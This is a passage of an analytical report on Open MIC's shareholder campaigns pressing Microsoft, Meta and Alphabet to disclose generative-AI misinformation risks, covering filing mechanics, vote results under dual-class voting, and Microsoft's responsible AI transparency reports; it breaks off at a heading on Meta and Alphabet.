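# Open MIC's Shareholder Campaigns on AI Risk at Big Tech: Influence and Limits

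## What does Open MIC ask of AI companies, and how does a shareholder proposal work?

Open MIC, short for the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative, is a US non-profit that works with investors to change how technology companies behave. Its main tool is the shareholder proposal, a shareholder's written request that the company puts to a vote of all its shareholders at the annual meeting. Since 2023, Open MIC and its partners have used these proposals to press Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. They worry that the software makes things up (misinformation) and that people can use it to deceive others on purpose (disinformation).

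Open MIC says it was founded in 2007. Michael Connor led it from then until December 2025, when Open MIC (2025) announced Audrey Mocle as the new executive director. Mocle, a lawyer in Toronto, had been deputy director since 2022 and previously led the human rights programme at the Royal Bank of Canada.

### Who files the proposals

Only shareholders can file proposals, so Open MIC depends on partners that own shares. A filer must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one, according to the *Proxy Paper* (2024) on Microsoft from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. These are small stakes in a company that was worth about $3.3 trillion at the time.

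Arjuna Capital, a wealth manager with a focus on sustainability, has been Open MIC's most important partner. According to Glass Lewis, it managed $458 million in March 2024 for 155 clients, most of them wealthy individuals. If Arjuna had invested all of it in Microsoft, it would have owned about 0.014% of the company, while Vanguard, the largest shareholder, owned 9%. The filers' own votes therefore have almost no effect on the result, and the campaign consists of persuading much bigger investors to agree with them.

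The other regular partners are Ekō, a campaign group with shareholders among its members, and Azzad Asset Management. Vancity Investment Management, a Vancouver firm, joined for the most recent proposal. A lead filer normally deals with the company for the group, while co-filers add their names and shareholdings.

| Annual meeting | Lead filer | Open MIC's role | Other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
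| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Co-filer | Ekō, Azzad, Meyer Memorial Trust, Marguerite Casey Foundation |
| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Co-filer | Ekō, Azzad |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Co-filer | Ekō, Azzad |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Co-filer | Ekō |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity | Supporter | None named |

Open MIC is most visible in the work around the vote. Before the 2024 Meta and Alphabet meetings, it lobbied shareholders, asset managers and proxy advisers, and wrote a messaging guide, *2024 Shareholder Resolutions on Generative AI & Disinformation*, for investors to use when talking to the companies. This was a real contribution, but Arjuna deserves at least as much credit for the results of 2023 and 2024. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) says that Vancity filed in 2026 "with support from Open MIC", which is an even looser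 connection.

### Proposal 13 at Microsoft, step by step

The group announced its first filing on 12 July 2023 in Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Arjuna filed the proposal on behalf of long-term Microsoft shareholder Krist Novoselic, the co-founder and bassist of Nirvana.

The filing relied on Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting that lists every item up for a vote. Microsoft therefore sent the proposal to the owners of its 7.4 billion shares, whom Novoselic and Arjuna would otherwise have had to find and write to at their own expense.

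A proposal consists of a page or so of reasons followed by a resolution. *Report on Misinformation and Disinformation* cited Microsoft's reported investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's own warning that its Bing search engine could give answers that "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". The filers also raised a legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, but many lawyers doubt that it covers text written by a company's own AI system.

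The resolution requested a report from the board within a year of the meeting and an update every year after that. The report would assess the risks to Microsoft's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from the company's role in falsehoods generated or spread by AI. It would also describe any steps Microsoft planned to remedy the harm and how effective its efforts were. The board could leave out trade secrets and keep the cost reasonable.

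A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot can send SEC staff a no-action request, which asks them to confirm that they will not object. One permitted ground is that the proposal deals with "ordinary business", which the rule leaves to management. Apple and Disney made this argument against AI transparency proposals from funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation. SEC staff did not accept it, as Meredith Ervine reported in *SEC Staff Unable to Concur with No Action Requests* (2024). Microsoft included the misinformation proposal on its 2023 ballot as item 13, one of nine shareholder proposals, all of which the board opposed.

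A board may answer each proposal in the proxy statement, and Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023) contains the board's two-page answer to this one. The board mainly argued that the company already reported on the subject. Microsoft filed reports under the European and Australian codes of practice on disinformation, and in July 2023 it had promised the US government an annual transparency report on how it governs AI, with the first due before June 2024. The board also described practical measures, such as cryptographic labels on images from Microsoft's AI tools. The filers had complained that Microsoft had closed its AI ethics and society team. The board replied that the final step affected seven people and that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. It concluded that another report was "unnecessary".

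Arjuna answered on 7 November with an exempt solicitation, a public filing in which a shareholder argues for a vote without collecting other shareholders' proxies (their authority to vote on their behalf). In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023), Arjuna argued that Microsoft's existing reports described policies and commitments, whereas the filers wanted the company to assess the risk and evaluate whether the safeguards worked. As evidence, it cited incidents from the previous months, including a Washington Post test in which about 10% of Bing's AI answers were inadequate or inaccurate.

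Arjuna seems to have been right on that narrow point. Microsoft had promised to publish information about its approach to reducing the risk, but the board's statement did not commit the company to estimate how large the risk was or to measure whether the approach succeeded. Shareholders were voting on whether to ask for a separate annual report, however, and the board could still reasonably doubt that they needed one to learn this.

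Many institutional investors own shares in thousands of companies and buy advice on how to vote. Companies and shareholder proponents both try to persuade the two best-known advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. When the same proposal returned to Microsoft's ballot in 2024, Glass Lewis met the company in October and a shareholder proponent two days later. Although Glass Lewis trusts the board's judgment by default, it recommended a vote for the misinformation proposal because the information "could be decision-useful for shareholders". It advised against three of the other five shareholder proposals. ISS had recommended votes in favour at Meta and Alphabet that spring, according to Open MIC's chronology of the campaign.

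Novoselic presented Proposal 13 at Microsoft's online meeting on 7 December 2023. To pass, it needed more votes for than against, not counting abstentions. It failed, with about 21% in favour.

Even a majority vote would not have forced Microsoft to write the report. Corporate law puts the board in charge of running the company, so filers word their proposals as requests. Glass Lewis calls the Microsoft proposal "precatory", the legal term for a request that carries no obligation. Open MIC also describes the votes as non-binding and values them as a signal of what shareholders think.

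Since a vote only sends a signal, filers often prefer to bargain. Of the AFL-CIO's proposals from the same season, Apple's went to a vote in February 2024 and lost. At Disney, which had also failed to get the SEC staff's backing, the federation withdrew its proposal after the company agreed to disclose more, and it did the same at Comcast, as Hudson (2024) reported in *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks*. A place on the ballot gives filers leverage because companies would often rather avoid a vote. A filer that withdraws gives up the public count, and outsiders may never learn exactly what the company promised. Open MIC reports such withdrawals for proposals on cybersecurity and privacy, but the filers of the 2023 and 2024 misinformation proposals went to a vote each time.

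### The later filings, and the gap in 2025

By January 2024 the group had also filed at Meta and Alphabet. The filers used nearly the same text at Meta as at Microsoft, but asked how Meta "will measure the effectiveness" of its remedies instead of asking about the effectiveness itself. Both boards replied much as Microsoft's had. Meta's pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and Alphabet's to its risk frameworks and public reporting, according to Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*. Meta's shareholders voted on 29 May 2024 and Alphabet's on 7 June.

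On 16 July 2024 Open MIC announced that it, Arjuna and Ekō had refiled the 2023 resolution at Microsoft, word for word. They had presumably submitted it some weeks earlier, since Microsoft's deadline for proposals was 26 June. By the time of the announcement, Microsoft had published the transparency report it had promised, but the filers judged that it did not satisfy their request. The resolution went to a vote as Proposal 8 on 10 December 2024.

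No AI proposal backed by Open MIC appears to have reached a vote in 2025. The group's campaign chronology ends in October 2024, and its news pages list no such vote for the following year. It still addressed investors on AI. In a March 2025 article, for example, it urged scepticism about the financial returns companies promise from artificial general intelligence.

AI remained on Microsoft's ballot without them. Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data service, summarises six shareholder proposals for the meeting of 5 December 2025. None concerned misinformation, but two concerned AI. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, lists both in its database. One set of filers wanted a *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, about bias against religious or political views. The other wanted a *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight*.

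The misinformation proposal was missing from Microsoft's 2025 ballot most likely because its filers did not resubmit it, though a private withdrawal would look the same from outside. Neither the filers nor Microsoft seems to have explained its absence publicly. Microsoft excluded two other proposals that year and gave its reasons in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), but neither came from Arjuna or Open MIC. One was from Chris Mueller, who in the view of SEC staff had not met the rule's share-ownership requirement. The other was from John Chevedden, and Microsoft said it had arrived late.

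### A different request to Alphabet in 2026

Open MIC announced Vancity's proposal at Alphabet on 24 February 2026, and shareholders voted on it at that year's annual meeting. PRI lists the proposal as *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, but its full text differs a good deal from that of the earlier proposals. Shareholders asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of "additional actions the company could take" against the spread of false information on its platform, and to publish a summary. If the board and management wished, the report could cover further use of human reviewers, algorithms or whistleblowers to find and remove falsehoods sooner.

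Vancity's version has the clear advantage that an outsider would do the assessment, whereas under the 2023 text Microsoft's board would have assessed its own company. But it calls for only a single assessment, with no annual update, and no longer includes an account of the risks to the company's finances or to public welfare. The filers also did not explicitly ask how well Alphabet's present safeguards work. Anima, an asset manager that declared its support in advance, said it did so because the assessment would help shareholders judge the effectiveness of current measures. An assessor would probably have to look at those measures before suggesting additions, but the resolution does not require a finding on them.

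The scope is also wider than the title suggests. The resolution covers false information on the platform from any source, while nearly all the supporting reasons concern generative AI. Among them are lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI and an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, which found that Gemini, Google's AI model, spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. (In its press release Open MIC attached the 17% to Google's AI search summaries. The proposal gives it for Gemini, and mentions the search summaries separately.)

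All five proposals concern disclosure about false information. None of them would limit how a company trains its AI models or when it releases them. Arjuna cited the March 2023 open letter in which AI experts called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but only as evidence of risk, and it did not ask Microsoft to pause anything. Filers have a reason to avoid such demands, since under the rule a company could more easily exclude a proposal as ordinary business if it told management which products to build or delay. Vancity's proposal comes closest to addressing the products themselves, because the assessor would name specific steps Alphabet could take, though Alphabet would not have to take any of them.

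## How much support did the proposals win, and what do the percentages mean?

None of the five misinformation proposals passed. Support ranged from 21.2% for the first, at Microsoft in 2023, down to 9.3% for the latest, at Alphabet in 2026. These percentages are certified votes, the official results. At Meta and Alphabet, certified votes give extra weight to founders and other insiders, who hold most of the shares that carry ten votes each. Open MIC therefore prefers to quote the independent vote, an estimate of support among the remaining shareholders.

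| Annual meeting | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Certified vote | Independent vote (estimate) | Rank among shareholder proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 1,075 | 4,004 | 21.2% | Same as certified | 3rd of 9 |
| Meta, 2024 | 839 | 4,175 | 16.7% | 53.6% | 5th of 10 |
| Alphabet, 2024 | 2,223 | 10,396 | 17.61% | 45.7%, or at least 52% | 3rd of 12 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 957 | 4,168 | 18.67% | Same as certified | 3rd of 6 |
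| Alphabet, 2026 | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.30% (9.26% with abstentions) | 25% to 29% | 3rd of 10 |

The percentages exclude abstentions unless marked otherwise. Alphabet counts abstentions as votes against, so its 2026 result appears as 9.26% in some places and 9.30% in others.

### Ten votes per share at Alphabet

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Class B shares do not trade on an exchange. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5,823,665,113 Class A shares and 835,779,041 Class B shares. Class B therefore had about 8,358 million votes, or 58.9% of the total, but only 6.9% of the company's shares. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled 52.7% of the votes, according to the analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). It takes its vote totals from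 Alphabet's Form 8-K, the filing in which a US company reports its voting results to the SEC.

Alphabet does not publish results by class, so anyone who wants to know how outside shareholders voted has to estimate it. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted with the board, which opposed the proposal:

1. Shareholders cast about 11,180 million votes against. Subtracting 8,358 million Class B votes leaves 2,822 million outside votes against.
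2. Adding the 1,146 million votes in favour gives an outside total of 3,968 million.
3. The votes in favour are 28.9% of that total. If the 44 million abstentions also count, the figure is 28.6%.

Open MIC's *Google’s AI Misinformation Risk* gives the first of these figures and the filings analysis gives the second.

Even unanimous support from outside shareholders would not have been enough to pass the proposal. Excluding Class B shares, shareholders cast about 4,013 million of the 12,370 million votes, counting abstentions. If all of those had been in favour, the certified result would have been 32%. Another proposal on the same ballot, which asked for one vote per share, came close to this limit. It won an estimated 95.9% of the outside vote but lost with a certified 31.1%.

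The 28.9% is best read as an upper limit on outside support. If some Class B holders supported the misinformation proposal or did not vote, more of the opposition must have come from Class A, and outside support was lower. Directors and executives held 92.2% of the Class B shares. Removing only their votes, about 7,706 million, lowers the estimate to 24.8%.

### The 2024 votes at Meta and Alphabet

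Open MIC has published two figures for the independent shareholder vote at Meta: 53.6% in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* and 56.3% in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024).

The company's own numbers support 53.6%, not 56.3%. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) lists 3,448,102,660 Class B "shares" at the meeting, but this must be the number of votes, because adding the 1,781 million Class A shares gives almost exactly the total number of votes in the director elections. Without those Class B votes, about 839 million votes were in favour and 727 million against, which is 53.6% support. Reaching 56.3% would require removing 76 million more votes than Class B had at the meeting, so that figure is probably 53.6% with two digits swapped.

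Assuming Class B voted against the proposal, a majority of Meta's outside shareholders therefore supported it. But Open MIC overstated the value of their shares. It gave a figure of $635 billion, or $757 for each of their 839 million shares, at a time when Meta traded below $500. It seems to have applied the 53.6% to the value of the whole company.

Outside shareholders at Meta were also unhappy about several other issues. Five of the ten shareholder proposals won an independent majority that day, and the misinformation proposal's majority was the smallest. The child safety proposal won about 59% by the same calculation.

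At Alphabet, the group may have understated its 2024 result. Its figure of 45.7% implies that it subtracted about 7,755 million votes, roughly what the founders and other insiders would have held. For 2026 it subtracted all Class B votes. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) does not give the number of Class B shares that year, but it was probably at least as large as in 2026, since holders sometimes convert Class B shares into Class A. If so, the 2026 method gives at least 52% for 2024, a narrow majority.

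Open MIC's published figures of 45.7% and 28.9% were calculated on different bases, so comparing them understates the decline. On a consistent basis, outside support at Alphabet roughly halved, from about 46% to 25% by one method or from at least 52% to 29% by the other.

### Microsoft has no founder to blame

Microsoft has one vote per share, and Glass Lewis (2024) put inside ownership at 0.00% after rounding, so the certified votes directly measure what investors wanted. About four-fifths of the votes went against the proposal both times. Supporters in 2023 included Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers. These are very large investors, but most other big shareholders must have disagreed with them.

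Support for the misinformation proposal then fell by 2.5 percentage points in 2024, although its wording had not changed. Shareholders also voted again on two other proposals that year. Support for the one about weapons development barely changed, from 15.19% in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023) to 15.26% in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024). Support for the other, on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, fell from 33.57% to 32.03%. Neither lost as much support as the misinformation proposal, so a general change in investors' attitudes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Microsoft had published its first AI transparency report between the two votes, and some investors may have decided that this was enough.

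It is harder to explain why nearly the same text won more than twice as much support from outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet. ISS recommended a vote in favour at both. Both companies also own platforms where false information spreads, such as Facebook and YouTube, so the risk may have seemed more immediate. Outside shareholders may also be more willing to cast a protest vote when they know that the founders will decide the result. If that last explanation is right, the 53.6% support from outside shareholders at Meta does not mean that the proposal would have passed at a company without a controlling founder.

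Open MIC argues that a vote above 20% shows substantial concern, and that many boards and institutional investors treat such a vote as a mandate for dialogue. The 20% threshold is a rule of thumb with no legal force. Among the certified votes, only the 2023 vote at Microsoft reached it.

### Why investors voted as they did

A few investors announced their votes in advance and gave reasons. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, the database entry for Alphabet's 2024 vote, includes the reason Whitley Asset Management gave. Whitley's "decision-useful" reason matches word for word the one Glass Lewis gave at Microsoft later that year, so Whitley probably took it from Glass Lewis's standard analysis.

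EdenTree, which also supported the misinformation proposal at Alphabet, said the proposal would formalise the audit committee's oversight of AI. The proposal did not ask for this, though another on the same ballot concerned board oversight of AI. EdenTree's explanation may be attached to the wrong vote. Either way, it is poor evidence of demand for a misinformation report.

Advisers' recommendations probably mattered more than these individual statements. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. But ISS may favour proposals that investors would have liked anyway, so this does not prove that its recommendations caused the difference.

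Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) attributes the low votes to investors' reluctance to overrule boards. Investors expect boards to oversee AI, but will rarely overrule them unless the filer identifies a clear problem and proposes a sensible solution, according to the paper. A proposal to write AI oversight into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee won only 3.7% in 2026.

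The same reluctance may have reduced support for Vancity's proposal, which was more prescriptive than the earlier ones. But the filer, the text and the market had all changed since 2024, and one vote is not enough to separate their effects.

### Averages, and what goes into them

The proposal at Microsoft won 18.67% support in December 2024. The nearest market-wide figure for that year covers only environmental proposals, which averaged 18%, so the Microsoft result was ordinary for its time. It would have been well above the 2025 average of 10%. Both averages are Conference Board data reported in Mondaq's *No environmental shareholder resolutions passed during 2025 proxy season* (2025).

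Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) and Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) give combined figures for environmental and social proposals. Morningstar's figures cover years ending in June, and Westcott's cover the first half of 2026. Both also give averages that exclude anti-ESG proposals, which come from conservative groups opposed to progressive corporate policies.

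| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental only (Mondaq) | 18% | 10% | n/a |
| Environmental and social (Morningstar) | n/a | 12.8% or 14.3% | 11.8% |
| The same, without anti-ESG proposals (Morningstar) | n/a | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Environmental and social (Westcott) | n/a | n/a | 10% |
| The same, without conservative proposals (Westcott) | n/a | n/a | 15.2% |
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (Glass Lewis) | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |

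(Morningstar gives both figures for 2025 in the same article.)

Average support for the environmental and social proposals that Morningstar counted fell in 2026 because anti-ESG proposals made up more of the total. Support for conventional proposals rose from the year before. Anti-ESG groups filed a third of the proposals, and these averaged 1.2% support, while the other two-thirds averaged 18.0%. Combined, these figures give an overall average of about 12%, close to the published 11.8%.

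This probably explains some of the disagreement about 2026. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that support for environmental and social proposals kept declining, while Westcott and Morningstar say it stabilised.

Average support for conventional proposals is also hard to interpret because far fewer were counted. Morningstar counted fewer than 100 in 2026, compared with more than 300 two years earlier. If filers dropped their weakest proposals first, the average would rise even if no investor became more sympathetic.

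Alphabet's certified vote in 2026 was 9.3%, well below the conventional averages of 15% to 18%. Most of the companies in those averages have no controlling founder, so Alphabet's independent vote of 25% to 29% is the fairer comparison, and it was clearly above average.

In Glass Lewis's figures, support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% to 7.6% in two years. The mix of proposals changed here too, which seems to explain most of the drop between 2025 and 2026. The three companies' ballots included at least ten AI proposals in 2026, more than ever before, and some of the new ones won very little support. Support for proposals that appeared in both years held fairly steady. One on data centres and climate goals went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon, and one on AI training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta.

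The 2024 starting point is also odd, because that year's five explicitly AI-related proposals at Meta and Alphabet won between 7.4% and 18.6%. Either Amazon's results were much higher or Glass Lewis counted a wider set of proposals as AI-related.

A similar proposal at Microsoft is a better test. In December 2025, shareholders voted on a proposal requesting a report on whether the company's human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud products, as described in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Like the misinformation filers, its supporters wanted evidence that existing safeguards worked. The proposal won 26.34% on its first attempt, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), more than the misinformation proposal ever won there.

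They could also cite a specific failure. In September 2025, after a Guardian investigation, Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services over the surveillance of Palestinian civilians. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it. The misinformation filers had mostly cited chatbot errors and general warnings, which a board can more easily answer by describing its policies.

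The proposal is due for another vote on 8 December 2026. Its filers now hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still only about 0.01 percent of the company.

### Two kinds of conservative AI proposal

Conservative groups have also filed AI proposals at these companies, and support has varied widely by subject. Proposals that accuse the companies of bias or censorship win almost no support. A 2025 proposal asking Microsoft for a report on AI censorship received 0.69% of the vote. The proponent argued in the supporting statement, printed by PRI, that policies against "misinformation" are vague and invite the suppression of legitimate views. A companion proposal about censorship risks in Microsoft's European security programme received 0.79%.

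At least one such filing responded to Open MIC's campaign. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* contains a proposal at Alphabet objecting to growing calls for censorship and citing the previous year's shareholder request for a misinformation report as an example.

Proposals about AI data sourcing are much more popular than those about misinformation. In 2024, Microsoft's shareholders voted on a request for an annual report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to train AI. It won 36.19%, almost double the misinformation proposal's share on the same ballot. Its text, which appears in PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, is almost identical to that of a proposal at Meta and Alphabet that Glass Lewis attributes to the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group. The NLPC's version won 12.2% at Alphabet in 2026, or an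 estimated 37.6% excluding Class B shares, and again beat the misinformation proposal.

The request also follows, almost phrase by phrase, the one Arjuna and Open MIC made to Microsoft a year earlier, with only the subject changed.

Investors may have worried more about unlicensed data because the cost was easier to see. The proposal cited a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. Anima, the asset manager that later backed Vancity's proposal, said disclosure would help investors assess how Microsoft was managing the risks of using external data.

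Shareholders vote on each proposal separately and can support them all, so these proposals did not automatically take support away from Open MIC's. Kutxabank, VidaCaixa, Thematics and EdenTree all declared support for both the misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2024 and the training-data proposal at Microsoft later that year. They seem to have judged each proposal by its request, regardless of the filer's politics.

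The NLPC's results also show little sign of competition for votes. Its proposal won 12.31% at Alphabet in 2025, when no misinformation proposal was on the ballot, and 12.21% in 2026, when one was.

An AI proposal could still lose support when another appears on the same ballot. Support for the misinformation proposal at Microsoft fell in the year the training-data proposal appeared beside it, and some investors may have felt that one new AI report was enough. But the drop was small, and Microsoft's new transparency report could explain it equally well. A similar proposal on AI data won only 13.36% at Microsoft in 2025, with no misinformation proposal beside it, so support for AI reports could fall steeply even without a competing proposal from Open MIC.

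The conservative filings also did not push Open MIC's off the ballot. Companies may leave out a proposal that duplicates one they have already received, but Microsoft in 2024 and Alphabet in 2026 included both. The conservative filings did lower the market-wide averages, which makes the campaign's results look better by comparison. Alphabet's certified 9.3% is close to Westcott's overall average of 10%, but well below the 15.2% average for proposals from non-conservative filers.

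## Did the companies change anything because of the campaign?

None of the misinformation proposals passed, but Open MIC argues that as little as 10% support often leads executives to address an issue. The best candidate for such a response is Microsoft's first annual report on responsible AI, published in May 2024, five months after 21% of the votes backed the proposal there. Whether the campaign deserves credit depends on the timing, whether Microsoft acknowledged any influence, how closely the report matched the request, and what else could have led to it.

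### When Microsoft promised the report

The December 2023 vote did not cause the report, since Microsoft had already promised it in July.

The filing itself is harder to rule out as a cause of the promise, because it came slightly earlier. Open MIC announced the proposal on 12 July 2023. Microsoft (2023) dated its list of 14 voluntary AI commitments 19 July and announced them on 21 July in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023). Microsoft may have had the proposal for some weeks by then, judging by the following year's deadline for shareholder proposals, which was in June.

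Even so, the proposal probably does not explain why Microsoft promised an annual report. The report was item 13 on a list that also covered cybersecurity, testing before release and support for a licensing system for powerful models. Microsoft drew up the list to accompany commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House. Under item 13, it promised to describe its governance systems and provide case studies. It did not mention misinformation there, as it probably would have if it had been responding to a proposal on that subject.

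Government pressure is not a full explanation either. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that the annual report went beyond the White House commitments. Publishing it was therefore Microsoft's choice. The company was trying to influence future AI rules at the time, and had reasons to look open that were unrelated to its shareholders.

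There is a stronger case that the campaign influenced part of the report's contents. In its statement against the proposal, which GeekWire reprinted, the board said the coming report would include "key information" about how Microsoft reduces the risk of misinformation. That information would cover Microsoft's own products, its partnership with OpenAI and its tools for the wider information ecosystem. Item 13 had contained no such promise. The board made it in response to the proposal, so the proposal at least got Microsoft to commit publicly to covering misinformation.

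Microsoft might well have covered misinformation without the campaign. In February 2024, a major election year, Microsoft and 19 other companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. Much of the report's section on misinformation concerns that accord and Microsoft's labels for AI-generated images, which it had promised in the same July list.

Smith and Crampton credited the July 2023 commitment and did not mention investors in the foreword. Open MIC accepts that Microsoft does not present the report as a response to the proposal. This is only weak evidence against the campaign's influence, because a board that had just called the filers' request "unnecessary" was unlikely to credit them.

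### What the filers asked for and what they got

| Request | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to Microsoft's operations and finances | Inadequate, according to Open MIC | No assessment for misinformation |
| Assess risks to the public | Describes risks, especially to elections | Describes risks, mainly fraud, scams and deepfakes |
| Describe steps to reduce harm | Image labels, filters, election tools | Labels, watermarks, training for election officials and journalists |
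| Show whether the steps work | One test of misleading images, plus some accuracy figures | No rate for false information |
| Update every year | First edition | Third edition |

The closest match to the request was a test of Microsoft Designer, an image generator. NewsGuard, whose tests of ChatGPT the filers had cited in their proposal, asked Designer for pictures that supported prominent false stories about politics, elections and international affairs. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its filters and safety instructions, reran the prompts that had produced problematic content, and found such content in 3.6% of the images.

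Open MIC called this a valuable case study because it had a measurable result, an outside tester and a clear response from the company. The filers wanted similar figures for Microsoft's AI products generally, in a form outsiders could compare from year to year.

Microsoft did not make clear what the second figure, 3.6%, is a share of. Ten images out of the original 275 would be 3.6%, so it may have counted the images that passed the first time as passing again. Its description could also mean 3.6% of the images from the failed prompts alone, which would be a much bigger improvement. Microsoft also ran the second test itself, on prompts it had just had a chance to fix, and results might have been worse on new prompts. Neither test shows how often people use Designer to make misleading pictures.

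Microsoft also published accuracy figures for Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own chatbots. Open MIC did not mention these figures in its critique. After Microsoft changed the instructions given to the underlying model, the pass rate for answers to on-topic questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7%, and citation accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The figures are relevant because the filers had complained about chatbots inventing facts, though their main example was ChatGPT.

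In other places Microsoft described a measurement without giving the result. For example, it said it measures the success rate of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards. Open MIC reasoned that the company must have data on them and had chosen not to publish it. That seems right, at least for tests before release.

Open MIC made a similar complaint about Microsoft's review of "sensitive uses" of AI. Employees must submit an AI project for this extra review if it could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life. The reviewers received 300 submissions in 2023, nearly 70% of them about generative AI. Open MIC objected that Microsoft did not disclose how many of the concerns its leadership had confirmed, or what the hazards were.

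A submission only starts a review, so Open MIC made these cases sound worse than they were when it described them as potentially damaging applications that employees had flagged. One of Microsoft's examples, a product that helps security staff respond to cyberattacks, came out of its review with better warnings against relying too heavily on its output. The objection is still a good one, because shareholders cannot tell how much difference the reviews make without knowing how many projects the reviewers stopped, changed or approved unchanged.

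Open MIC was less fair when it claimed that Microsoft gave no details of what its 30 responsible AI tools do. Microsoft described several of them, including PyRIT, a free program that automatically searches an AI system for harmful outputs. Microsoft also reported how many times developers had copied PyRIT.

Microsoft has maintained that its existing work is enough. At the 2023 meeting, according to GeekWire, Smith pointed to the company's AI principles, employee training and reviews before release, and added that the public also wanted a legal framework. When the proposal returned in 2024, the board again cited existing programmes and safeguards, GeekWire reported. By then shareholders could read a good deal about what Microsoft was doing but still had few figures on whether it worked.

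### Did later editions fill the gaps?

Microsoft has kept its promise to report every year. In the foreword to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company thanked "stakeholders around the world" for feedback on the first edition and wrote that their insights had informed the second. It did not name these stakeholders, who could include investors but also customers, regulators and researchers.

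The most useful addition in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is its incident figures. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The company sorted these cases by impact, classing 28% as not a vulnerability, 21.3% as information disclosure and 13% as "AI-derived harm". This is closer to the kind of data the filers wanted, but misinformation has no category of its own.

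Microsoft still does not give the outcomes of its sensitive-use reviews, two years after Open MIC asked for them. The company reviewed more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% involved AI agents and similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

The 2026 edition is less informative about images than the first. Microsoft reviewed more than 2,000 pictures by hand for its image generator MAI-Image-2 and reported that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful, without giving the number. The main risks its developers identified were violence, nudity and child safety. The edition includes no new test with false political stories like the one NewsGuard ran.

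A figure would also help with health information. Microsoft estimates that people ask its consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. Before releasing Copilot Health, a section of its chatbot that answers medical questions, the company identified answers without credible sources as a risk. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, helped evaluate the product. Microsoft describes the evaluation but doesn't report how often the answers were wrong.

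The later editions contain no more public measurements of misinformation than the earlier ones, which suggests that the votes did not persuade Microsoft to publish them. The filers may be partly responsible, since they appear not to have refiled the proposal in 2025. Microsoft has been more specific where the law requires it. It published summaries of the data used to train some of its models before a California law on the subject took effect, and names that law and the EU's AI Act as reasons for revising its model documentation.

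In 2024, after the first vote, Microsoft also commissioned a human rights impact assessment of generative AI. But it had already commissioned one on AI in 2018, and it presents both as part of its human rights policy. Other shareholders were also pressing the company on human rights at the time, so there is no particular reason to credit the misinformation campaign for the 2024 assessment.

### Meta and Alphabet

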